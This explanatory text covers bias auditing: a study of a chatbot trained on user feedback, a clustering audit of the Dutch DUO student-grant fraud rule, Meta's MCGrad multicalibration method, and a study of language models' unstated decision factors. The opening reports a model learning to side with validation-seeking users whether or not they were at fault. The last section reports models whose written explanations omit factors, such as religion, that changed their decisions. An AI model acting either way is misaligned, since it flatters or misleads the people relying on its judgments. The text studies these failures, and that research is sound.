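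When the users' goals stayed hidden in training, the model became more lenient with everyone. Its approval of people at fault started at 34% and rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation. Asking for honesty made little difference, as approval rose by 11 points for people who asked for it and by 13 for those who made no request. The opening messages in training gave only weak clues to what a user wanted, and the model so rarely challenged anyone that users who preferred candour had little chance to reward it.

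When the training conversations stated each user's goal, the model did learn to single out validation-seekers. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the others than before training. Zhang and colleagues also marked the two types of user with an arbitrary tag. The model did not learn to target the tagged group, which seems to conflict with the result for red and blue. But they tried this only once, and the run settled into a different pattern of rewards from the others, so they leave open whether a model needs a meaningful description of a group to single it out.

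## An audit of Dutch student-grant checks without demographic data

The hiring game and therapy chatbot studies compared groups that the researchers had created themselves. Auditors of a real system often don't know which groups to compare. Even if they suspect a bias against an ethnic minority, they may be unable to find out who belongs to it, because EU privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by having an algorithm sort people into clusters by their data, then comparing how a decision rule treated each cluster. They used the fraud checks on Dutch students who received a grant for living away from home, a case where they could verify the answer.

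### A score from three facts

Some students claimed the grant while registered at an address where they did not live. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch education agency, used a points rule to help decide whom to investigate. The rule relied mainly on three facts: the student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. The score was

R₁ × (R₂ + R₃).

R₂ came from a table of students' ages and distances from their parents. It ranged from 5 points, for students of 25 or older who lived more than 50 km away, to 120, for those of 18 or younger who shared their parents' postal code. R₁ depended on education: 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₃ was usually zero but could add as many as 30 points for some students over 20, depending on their age when they registered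 at their address. A total of 60 or more meant high risk.

For example, four students aged 21 who live 3 km from their parents would each start with 65 points from the table. The two vocational students would end up with 78 and 72, the student in higher professional education with 65, and the university student with 52. Only the university student would not be labelled high-risk.

DUO's staff then chose whom to visit from the scored list. A contractor made the visits, after which DUO could demand the money back and impose a fine. DUO scored more than 350,000 students. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch education ministry, DUO selected almost 25,000 for a home visit and penalised about 10,000.

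In 2023, journalists revealed that the inspectors mainly targeted students with a migration background (Erasmus Magazine, *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*). The minister stopped the selection at once, and in March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. In a November 2024 letter, the ministry announced €61 million in compensation: just over €47 million to reverse fines and repayment demands, and €14 million to carry this out (Ministerie van OCW, *Studiefinanciering*, 2024). Repayments began in September 2025. In April 2026 the ministry announced a further €80 million for damages, about half of it for administration. It plans to offer €500 to students who only had a visit, and €2,000 plus interest to those whom DUO penalised.

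Unlike the bank in the loan example, DUO could test its rule, because it had also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. Ministerie van OCW reports that in those samples, age and education level predicted misuse too poorly to justify their use. Distance predicted misuse to some extent, but only for certain distances and only among students in higher education. According to the legal news service DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that the risk factors were based on "experience and common sense". The extra checks on young vocational students qualify as targeting because they were adverse, they recurred for a decade, and DUO could not demonstrate any difference that explained them.

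### Splitting the students into clusters

Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya devised the method, Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering, in 2021 to find groups of users whom recommendation systems treat worse than others. It needs a dataset, the audited system's decisions and a bias metric, the quantity the auditor compares between groups. Holstege and colleagues used the share of students whom the rule labelled high risk as their metric. Using actual misuse instead was impractical because DUO had established the facts for only 3,179 students.

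The procedure has five steps:

1. Put all students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, take the one in which the bias metric has the greatest spread, measured by its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no label this is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share labelled high risk, so the spread is greatest when p is 50%.
3. Divide this cluster in two, so that students with similar data end up together. Holstege and colleagues used k-modes, which represents each cluster by its most common values and assigns a student to the cluster with the fewest mismatches.
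4. Keep the division if both halves reach a minimum size and at least one has an average on the metric no lower than that of the original cluster. Otherwise leave the cluster whole.
5. Return to step 2, until no cluster remains to try or the procedure reaches a set number of rounds.

The condition on averages in step 4 never blocks a division, because the average of a cluster always lies between the averages of its two halves, so only the minimum size does. Holstege and colleagues also allowed 1,000 rounds, enough to try every cluster, so the order in step 2 did not affect the result. With these settings, the high-risk labels influenced the clusters only through the choice of minimum size. For their main analysis, they tried four sizes, from 5,000 to 30,000 students, and kept the one that separated the clusters most clearly. The procedure is therefore less "bias-aware" than its name suggests,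 because it mostly groups students by education, age and distance, and the auditor then looks up how the rule treated each group.

### Where false alarms come from

Suppose a rule flags students at random, each with a 20% chance, and an auditor divides 1,000 students into ten clusters of 100. A cluster will have 20 flagged students on average, but chance typically moves the number up or down by about 4, and the highest of the ten will usually be around 26. An auditor who reports that cluster's 26% as evidence of bias would be mistaken, because the rule would flag about 20 of another 100 students who fit the same cluster.

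For this reason, Holstege and colleagues set aside a fifth of the students before they formed any clusters. They assigned each of these students to the nearest cluster and measured the differences only among them. The original method had no such test. In 1,000 simulated datasets without bias, the clusters differed substantially on the data that had produced them, but the differences disappeared on held-out data.

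Even with fresh data, an auditor who tests all ten clusters needs a stricter threshold. With the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one cluster stands out by accident is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.5%, which brings the chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. In the simulations, the correction kept false alarms within that limit but made the test miss more real differences.

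The simulations also revealed a problem that neither safeguard helps with. The researchers trained a model on outcomes decided by coin toss, and its predictions still differed between clusters, often significantly. Both the predictions and the clusters depend on the features, so clusters with different features tend to get different predictions even when there is nothing to predict. One remedy is to shuffle the outcomes many times and see how large the differences get from this effect alone. But this makes sense only for a model trained on outcomes, which DUO's rule was not.

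### Three clusters of students

Holstege and colleagues applied the method to 214,599 students who held the grant in 2014, leaving out those without a usable score. It produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Who is in it | High risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students, mostly living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Many students in higher professional education, of all ages | 19% | 17% |
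| 3 | 35,042 | More vocational students, closer to home, more often aged 15–18 or 25–50 | 50% | 41% |

Among the held-out students, the rule labelled 49% of cluster 3 high risk and 14% of everyone else. The size of this gap is more informative than its p-value, which was below 10⁻¹⁶. With 42,920 students in the test, even cluster 2's difference of two percentage points from the rest was highly significant. Differences between the clusters were also expected, because the rule assigned points for the same features that defined them.

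The data for 2019, when few students outside vocational education still received the grant, formed two clusters. The rule labelled 17% of students in the first cluster and 46% in the second as high risk. An estimated 14% of students in the first cluster and 36% in the second had a non-European background.

For privacy reasons, the researchers did not receive the migration background of individual students. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, instead supplied rounded totals for each of the 160 combinations of education (four types), age (five bands) and distance (eight categories). All students with the same combination belong to the same cluster, so adding up the totals should give a fairly accurate share of students with a migration background in each cluster. However, the totals can't show whether the high-risk students within a cluster were the ones with a migration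 background.

The method thus led to students with a non-European background, a group that discrimination law already protects. DUO had no data on their origin, and Cluster 3 was a loose proxy for them. By the estimates in the table, 59% of the cluster's members did not have such a background, and about two thirds of the students who did were in the other clusters.

Someone who saw only the clusters could easily have described the worst-treated one as vocational students who live near their parents, which might have suggested a bias by social class instead. Both readings may be right, since Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) calls DUO's profiling discrimination by socio-economic status as well as by race. A cluster can give an auditor a reason to investigate, but it does not show which of its members' shared traits explains their treatment. Holstege and colleagues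 see the tool as a starting point for human experts, who must judge whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

### An easy case for the method

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) contains the first version of this analysis. It points out that the clustering algorithm had no access to the logic of DUO's rule and still found some similar groups among those labelled high risk. Algorithm Audit is a Dutch foundation that develops the clustering tool, and four of the later study's seven authors work there.

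That is true, but the only features the algorithm could sort by were the rule's three main inputs, education, age and distance. Apart from the occasional R₃ points, these determine the score, so any sensible way of dividing students by them will separate some high scores from low ones. A cluster with many high scores was also likely to contain many students with a non-European background, because the rule labelled them high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin.

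The clusters only roughly summarize the rule, which fits on one page, so anyone with access to the rule could have learned more from its table of points. On the held-out data, cluster 3 contained only about 40% of the students labelled high risk, while cluster 2, whose average was unremarkable, contained 55%.

They also depend on the settings. In the addendum's run, which required at least 25,000 students per cluster, the shares labelled high risk were 3%, 21% and 53%. These are close to the later figures, but the worst-treated cluster had 27,196 students instead of 35,042, and all 27,196 were in the upper two levels of vocational training. Students at the lower two levels must have been in clusters with lower averages, even though the rule gave them its highest education factor. Algorithm Audit found that attending those lower levels correlated strongly with a non-European background, so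 an auditor who looked only at the worst-treated cluster would have missed one of the main proxies.

Most of the unequal treatment arose when staff chose whom to visit, after the rule had assigned risk labels. Algorithm Audit calculated from the statistics office's totals that DUO's staff selected students with a non-European background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Among students with a high-risk label, the ratio was still 5.5. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Staff had instructions to exclude student housing, for example, and they considered factors such as whether a student lived with relatives and how many people shared the floor space.

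The clustering could not have revealed this because its bias metric covered only the rule's labels. An auditor could use selection for a visit as the metric instead, but the three features contain no information about housing or relatives, so the clusters would not show which instruction was responsible. Proven misuse would be a worse metric. In 2014, 86% of the students whom DUO found to have misused the grant had a non-European background, compared with 22% of all recipients. Algorithm Audit attributes this gap largely to heavier checks on students with a non-European background. The random samples were too small to show whether misuse was more common among them.

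### With hundreds of features

The bank in the loan example might have 300 facts about each applicant, from browser type to scrolling speed. Suppose each is a yes-or-no fact that is true of half of all applicants, and the model refuses people with a particular combination of three. Two applicants who share this combination but are otherwise unrelated will differ on about half of the other 297 facts, or roughly 148. A pair that also differs on those three will have about 151 differences. Both numbers typically vary by about 9 in either direction by chance, so an algorithm that groups people by overall similarity would be very unlikely to put the refused applicants together.

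Clustering would group people by whichever features tend to occur together, such as those that distinguish phone users from laptop users, whether or not the model uses them. This did not matter with DUO's rule, because every feature affected the score. A study on openresearch.amsterdam describes a variant that might work better. It adds the classifier's errors to the data as an extra feature and gives them more weight than the other features, so misclassified people tend to end up in the same cluster. But the members of a cluster may then have little in common except the errors, which would make the finding circular.

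Even a cluster that captured the refused applicants would be harder to describe than a DUO cluster. The centre of a DUO cluster is a short list of typical values, which a reader can immediately put into words. With 300 features, the list would have 300 entries, and an analyst would have to work out which ones matter and then test the description on new applicants. If no description worked, the method would have found an incomprehensible group, but the DUO audit provides no evidence that the method can find one.

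The method can also miss small groups. Holstege and colleagues tried minimum cluster sizes no lower than 5,000 for the 2014 data and 1,000 for the smaller 2019 data, in both cases about 3% of the students used to form the clusters. A group as rare as the 2% of users whom the therapy chatbot learned to exploit could not have had its own cluster. An auditor can lower the minimum, but that produces more clusters, each with fewer people to test and a stricter threshold. The method also places each person in exactly one cluster, whereas Meta's approach, described in the next section, corrects errors across many overlapping groups.

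Algorithm Audit offers the tool as a web application and as free software. The page for its *unsupervised bias detection* package advertises it as a way to detect complex bias without protected data, and links to one real-world audit. An earlier version of the page called the module experimental and advised experts to review its results carefully. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a single use case, which predates the DUO clusters by two months. The OECD's *Higher-dimensional bias in a BERT-based disinformation classifier* (2024) reports that, in this case, six AI experts reviewed the tool's results for a classifier of Twitter posts and judged the risk of proxy discrimination to be low. Algorithm Audit had no independent measure of discrimination comparable to the Dutch statistics, so this case does little to show how often the tool misses a real problem.

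DUO switched to random checks in 2023. The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) promised that, for a future risk-based system, it would test every proposed feature for correlation with migration background. Those tests require the kind of demographic data that the clustering tool was meant to do without. In June 2026, a Dutch state commission recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling altogether, with DUO as one of its examples, according to *State Commission*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine Cursor.

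## Meta's correction of errors in groups nobody has defined

Suppose that the bank in the loan example knows two yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they use an old browser and whether they scroll quickly. The four combinations are equally common, and in each of them exactly half of the applicants would repay. The bank's model predicts these chances of repayment:

| | Old browser | New browser | Average |
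|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scrollers | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Slow scrollers | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every prediction is off by 20 percentage points, but an auditor who compares people with old browsers to people with new ones finds no error, because the average prediction is 50% for both groups and half of each group repays. Comparing fast and slow scrollers gives the same result. If the bank lends only to people with a predicted chance of repaying of at least 60%, it refuses fast scrollers with new browsers and slow scrollers with old ones, although they are as likely to repay as the people it accepts.

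With two yes-or-no features, the auditor can check all four combinations. With 20, a group's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore each feature, which allows 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, groups. Each applicant belongs to about a million of them. Researchers at Meta have built a method called MCGrad that corrects errors in such groups without a list of them. It relies on theory from 2017.

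### Calibration and multicalibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, of all the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying, 70% should repay. In the table only half of them do, so the model is not calibrated. An auditor who sorted applicants by score, instead of by browser or scrolling speed, would have noticed the problem at once.

Sorting by score does not help with the reverse error. Suppose the model predicts 50% for everyone, while the percentages in the table are the true repayment rates. The model is then calibrated for the whole population, for each type of browser and for each scrolling speed. But it is wrong by 20 points for every combination of browser and scrolling speed, and the bank refuses two groups that repay 70% of the time.

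Multicalibration requires calibration within every group of a large family, and the groups may overlap. For every group h in the family and every range of scores g, the model has to satisfy

|E[h(X) · g(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α.

X is a person's features, f(X) is the predicted probability, and Y is the outcome, 1 if the person repays and 0 otherwise. h(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and g(f(X)) is 1 if the prediction is in the range and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the whole population, and α is the tolerance.

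In the first example, people with old browsers and predictions above 60% make up a quarter of all applicants and repay 20 percentage points less often than predicted, so the left side is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Without the factor g, the errors for fast and slow scrollers with old browsers would cancel. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, call the weaker requirement without g multiaccuracy. In the second example, everyone has the same score, so g makes no difference, and the error appears only if the family includes combinations of both features.

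### Groups that a computation can pick out

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration with the example of a similar lender. The lender's algorithm concentrates on customers expected to bring the most profit and gives every member of a poorer community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but members who would have repaid lose their chance of a loan.

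No method can guarantee accurate scores for every conceivable set of people, because one such set is everyone who repaid despite a low score, and scoring them correctly would take perfect foresight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to sufficiently large groups that a computation of limited complexity can identify from the data, such as groups defined by a combination of four attributes. Nobody has to name these groups, and they need not relate to sex or ethnicity.

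Their algorithm looks for a group and a score at which the predictions are off, shifts those predictions towards the truth, and repeats. If the affected people make up a share q of the population and their predictions are off by d on average, a full correction lowers the mean squared error by q·d². In the first example, each of the four corrections lowers it by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, and together they remove all 0.04 of the avoidable error. Because the error can't fall below zero, the algorithm can make only a limited number of sizeable corrections.

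For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any collection of models, a multicalibrated model exists whose squared error exceeds that of the best model in the collection by less than 6α.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied yes-or-no decisions instead of probabilities. In their example, a classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, and half of each race, but no black women. They call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with electoral districts drawn to favour one party. It can arise by accident. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fair often passed checks on single attributes but failed on combined groups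 in 2019 experiments.

Kearns and colleagues measure such treatment by multiplying a group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. For black women in the example, this gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A classifier has subgroup fairness if the product stays below a chosen limit for every group in the family. A second version compares false positive rates, the share of people with a negative outcome whom the classifier predicted to have a positive one.

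Black women are an easily described group, missed only by a list that treats race and sex separately. But Kearns and colleagues also tested groups defined by a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes. Even someone who knows all 18 attributes may struggle to say what people whose sum is above a certain value have in common.

Equal acceptance rates and accurate predictions can conflict. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts the risk of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering Ashkenazi Jews' predicted risk to match everyone else's would make the predictions useless to them. Multicalibration instead requires accurate predictions inside and outside the group. In lending, the case for accuracy is weaker, because a group's repayment record may result from past discrimination.

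### Why the worst-treated group is hard to find

The large number of groups is more of a problem for computing than for statistics. By a standard bound, the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so estimating the average error term for all 3.5 billion groups takes only about seven times as many cases as estimating it for one group with the same precision. But the auditor still has to search through the groups, and with 100 yes-or-no features there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them, far too many to check one by one.

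A cleverer search runs into agnostic learning, a problem known to be difficult. A program receives labelled examples and a family of simple rules, and has to find a rule that predicts the labels about as well as the best one in the family. "Agnostic" means that none of the rules needs to be fully correct. In the weak version, if a rule in the family beats guessing by some margin, the program only has to find a rule that beats guessing by a smaller margin.

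Kearns and colleagues show that finding a badly treated group is the same task as finding a rule that predicts labels better than guessing. Here the labels are the classifier's decisions, and each group gives a rule for predicting them. In the gerrymandering example, the rule "black women are rejected and everyone else is accepted" is right for three quarters of people, while guessing would be right for half. In general, if a classifier accepts half of all people, a group with share a and gap b gives a rule that is right with probability ½ + 2ab. Conversely, a rule that beats guessing identifies a group that the classifier treats differently. A fast method for one task would therefore solve the other.

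Under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve efficiently, no fast auditing method works for every dataset, even if each group is defined only by a combination of yes-or-no features. Knowing how the data are distributed helps only partly. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an approximate method for some cases where the distribution is known and shows that others are hard to solve efficiently. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness results to a simpler type of group.

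These are worst-case results, and ordinary machine learning regularly succeeds at tasks that are intractable in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a dataset on communities and crime, and trained a classifier with roughly equal false positive rates across the groups that 18 attributes could define. An auditor can use new data to verify that a group found this way is badly treated, but such a group may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

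### How MCGrad corrects a model

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses boosted decision trees to find the groups. A decision tree splits cases by their features, for example by browser age and then by scrolling speed, and assigns a correction to each of the final sets, called leaves. Boosting adds up many small trees, each reducing the error left by the earlier ones. MCGrad corrects an existing model's output, so it does not retrain the model, unlike methods that train for the worst-off group.

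The method needs the model's predictions, the true outcomes and a set of features, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set part of the data aside for validation.
2. Add the model's current prediction to each person's features.
3. Fit boosted trees that correct the predictions, by default with up to 94 trees of at most five leaves each.
4. Multiply the corrected scores by a constant, usually close to 1, because boosting deliberately makes its corrections slightly too small.
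5. Measure the loss on the validation data. If it has fallen, return to step 2 with the new predictions. Otherwise discard the last round.
6. Fit the chosen number of rounds again on all the data.

The loss is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. In the first example, it averages 0.78 before correction and 0.69 after, which is the lowest possible average when half the people in every group repay.

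The second step matters most because, with the prediction as a feature, a leaf can contain "people with old browsers and a predicted chance above 60%". This combines a group with a range of scores, as the formula for multicalibration does. Correcting these people's scores may create new errors among people who now share a score, so MCGrad runs several rounds. With only one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on six of the 11 public datasets that Tax and colleagues tested.

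The trees can miss errors, which is consistent with the hardness results. A standard tree chooses one split at a time, based on how much that split alone helps. In the second example, where the model predicts 50% for everyone, splitting by browser or scrolling speed brings no improvement until the tree has split by both. The tree finds the pattern only if chance variation in the data leads it to split on one of the two first. With two features this will soon happen, but the tree could easily miss a pattern that depends on five features out of 300.

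Small groups are also at a disadvantage. By default, a leaf must contain at least 160 people, and more if their predictions are close to 0% or 100% (about 2,000 when predictions are around 1%). This minimum prevents the method from fitting noise, but no leaf can isolate a group smaller than that. Tax and colleagues' definition of multicalibration likewise allows more error in smaller groups, where averages vary more by chance. A group with 2% of the population can be off by about seven times as much as the whole population.

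Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that, if each round of correction fits its trees well enough, the error on the training data shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. Their bound for new cases is much weaker, since halving it takes about 64 times as much data. It also assumes that corrections change smoothly with the prediction, which is not quite true of trees.

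Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that the Meta team's theoretical guarantees hold on average over the groups tested, and an average can hide one badly treated group. They prove a guarantee for the worst-treated group under a similar procedure, but the guarantee requires a near-optimal fit in each round and trees flexible enough to express every relevant correction.

### Results on public data and at Meta

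To compare MCGrad with other methods, Tax and colleagues used a measure from Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, whose authors largely overlap with MCGrad's. It computes the calibration error in each group, divides it by the error that chance would typically produce, and reports the largest result. They applied it both to a large collection of groups generated from the features and to fewer than 15 groups per dataset that earlier researchers had chosen. The table gives the average reduction in this error:

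| Method | Generated groups | Chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Tree method of Jin and colleagues (2025) | 12% | 51% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

Isotonic regression adjusts all scores along a single curve and ignores groups. The two methods in the middle received the list of chosen groups and helped those groups considerably, but did little for the others. MCGrad did about as well without the list, though its results varied widely. It reduced the error for generated groups by 93% on a census dataset about employment, but by only 4% on records of credit card defaults, the closest match to the loan example.

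Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million corrected predictions per second. On one platform, Meta tested it live on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits one S-shaped curve for everyone. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of them, and Meta switched to it. On a second platform, MCGrad lowered log loss for 88.7% of more than 120 models and, in a later period, for 80.3% of 65 models. The median gain was small, at 1.4% in the first period and 0.9% in the second.

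These figures measure overall log loss, overall calibration and how well a model separates positive from negative cases, all of which can improve while predictions for one group get worse. They are good evidence that the method is useful to a company, which matters because Meta's engineers would not accept a correction that made their models less accurate. The evidence that the method reduces errors within groups comes from the public datasets.

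Barlow and Titherington (2026) write in *Beyond average*, an article for the London School of Economics, that MCGrad guarantees it will not harm the original model. This guarantee holds only for the validation data. In the later period, log loss rose by at least 1.75% for a tenth of the models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mainly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations. But populations also change after a company starts using a model, and they acknowledge that the safeguard may then fail.

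Others have questioned whether a separate correction is worthwhile, since it uses data that could have gone into training the original model. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon report that Hansen and colleagues found ordinary calibration methods gave better multicalibration than a dedicated correction on some benchmarks. Tax and colleagues reply that their own results contradict this. Their comparison supports them for MCGrad, but the older algorithm's 1% for generated groups suggests that Hansen and colleagues reasonably doubted earlier methods.

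### Missing outcomes and unnamed groups

MCGrad needs true outcomes, which the bank lacks for anyone it refused. If the bank's model refuses nearly everyone with a certain browser and scrolling rhythm, MCGrad has almost no data for correcting the model's errors about them. The most severe exclusions are therefore the hardest to correct. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) explores corrections based on weak labels, which give partial or indirect information about outcomes, but the bank may not have even weak labels for applicants it refused.

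Recorded outcomes can also be misleading. For example, a model calibrated to the Dutch records of student-grant misuse would have reproduced the bias in which students inspectors visited. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that multicalibration does not address unfair data.

Users of the MCGrad software also have to choose the features. They supply columns such as country and content type without having to define groups from them. This is much easier than listing groups, which Tax and colleagues found many engineers struggled to do. But if the bank leaves out scrolling speed, MCGrad can't detect an error that depends on it unless other features happen to indicate how fast people scroll.

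Even a perfect correction may not help the people concerned. In the first example, it changes every prediction to 50%, so a bank with a 60% cut-off still refuses the applicants it refused before and now refuses everyone else too. In the second example, the correction helps because it raises the predictions for two groups from 50% to 70%. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that a well-calibrated model can still be unfair in fields such as banking and medicine.

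MCGrad outputs a corrected probability for each person rather than a list of groups. A single leaf is often easy to describe, since a tree with five leaves uses at most four splits. But each person's correction is the sum of values from many leaves. On a census dataset about income, MCGrad ran for 35 rounds, which at the default settings can mean up to 3,290 trees. A group that appears only when the trees are added together may have no short description.

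The companion measure of Guy and colleagues does identify the group with the strongest evidence of error. According to *Metrics Module*, part of MCGrad's documentation, by default it checks at most 1,000 groups, each defined by no more than three features. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 9,920 such groups, so the default covers about a tenth of them and a tiny fraction of the 3.5 billion possible groups. If the features are easy to describe, any group it reports will be too, such as people in one country who use one type of device. The measure can therefore find groups missing from the usual list, but it is not designed to find those that no short description fits.

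An analyst could look for these groups by comparing people's scores before and after the correction. If the scores of 500 applicants rose by 20 points or more, the analyst could try to describe what those applicants have in common and test the description on new applicants. Otherwise, a bank could correct its predictions for these people without learning what kind of applicant it had been underrating.

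## Searching for decision factors that language models do not mention

Unlike the models in the last two sections, which worked from columns of data, a language model can read a loan application as plain text and explain its decision in writing. But the explanation can leave out a factor that changed the decision, so an auditor can't rely on it to find every dubious factor. In one example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. Claude described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

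Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor an unverbalized bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but rarely appears in the model's stated reasons. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. Some of the factors they find may be sensible criteria that merely went unstated, and they leave it to the user to judge which.

### From 256 candidates to two

Researchers have long tested language models with paired inputs, two versions of a text that differ in one factor. They usually choose the factor themselves and tend to pick sex or race. Arcuschin and colleagues instead had a language model propose the factors. For example, they used this method to test Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications.

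First, a program turned each application into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and sorted the applications into ten clusters. OpenAI's o3 then read three applications from each cluster, 30 in all, and listed anything in them that might sway a biased human reader, without seeing any of the target model's decisions. For each candidate factor, o3 also wrote one instruction for strengthening it in a text, one for weakening it, and a guide for checking whether an explanation cites it. This produced 256 candidates, 65 of them duplicates.

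A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, used the instructions to write two versions of each application for every candidate factor. Another model then checked a sample of the pairs for other relevant changes. The researchers dropped any factor for which fewer than 75% of the checked pairs were free of such changes, which left 152 factors for loans. The check was harder to pass in the hiring task, where it removed 167 of 257 factors, because it is hard, for instance, to lengthen a résumé without adding achievements.

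The researchers then checked Gemma's explanations for mentions of each factor. They dropped 77 of the 152 factors because Gemma cited each of them in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications. They dropped another 55 because Gemma cited each of them in more than 30% of the cases where the two versions of an application got different decisions. Of the remaining 20, only two had a statistically significant effect. Gemma approved applications in flawless English 4.8 percentage points more often than the same applications with grammatical errors, and it approved formal applications 4.4 points more often than casual ones.

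### McNemar's test

A model's answers are partly random, so some decisions will differ between two versions even if the factor has no effect. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the differences favour one version. Suppose that a model judges a formal and a casual version of 1,000 applications:

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 600 | 70 |
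| Formal version rejected | 30 | 300 |

In 900 cases the decision is the same for both versions, so these cases give no evidence of a preference. The other 100 are flips. If tone made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and about 50 would favour the formal version, with a standard deviation of 5. Here 70 do. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of flip divided by their total, (70 − 30)²/(70 + 30) = 16, and a value this large would occur by chance only about six times in 100,000. The effect is (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points.

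Like the auditors of the Dutch student grants, Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05% for 100 candidates. The 70 to 30 split still passes easily. A 62 to 38 split, which occurs by chance about 2% of the time, would pass only without the correction.

The correction therefore excludes some small effects that may be real. In a separate run with 281 candidates, an older Gemma model approved women 2.2 percentage points more often than men. The p-value was 0.003, but the corrected threshold was below 0.0002, so the result was not counted as significant.

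To save money, the researchers start with 200 applications and double the number at each stage. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely, so they require much stronger evidence at the early stages. They also drop candidates that have almost no chance of reaching significance. These rules saved about a third of the cost, which came to roughly $5,000 for the whole study.

The published confidence intervals make the results look weaker than they are, because Arcuschin and colleagues computed them with a formula for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing. Only 35 of the 52 reported biases have a 95% interval that excludes zero. In the invented example, applying their formula to the 670 and 630 approvals gives an interval from about −0.2 to 8.2 points, while an interval based on the flips runs from 2.1 to 5.9 points.

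### Hiring, loans and admissions

The full study covers seven models and three tasks. Besides the loan applications, the models judged 1,336 résumés from an earlier hiring study by Karvonen and Marks and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The 52 biases range from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, and many are different wordings of the same factor. These are some examples:

| Task | Model | Favoured version | Difference in points |
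|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Flawless English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish language ability | 4.0 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female applicant | 6.0 |

Every gender bias in the study favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older prejudices, but they have no direct evidence for this.

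The Spanish result is hard to interpret, because the model may favor applicants who speak a second language or may be responding to the ethnicity that Spanish suggests. The researchers therefore tested four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs of résumés each. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 percentage points. French and German made little difference, and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This points towards ethnicity, but none of the results remained statistically significant after the correction, and QwQ was not among the four models.

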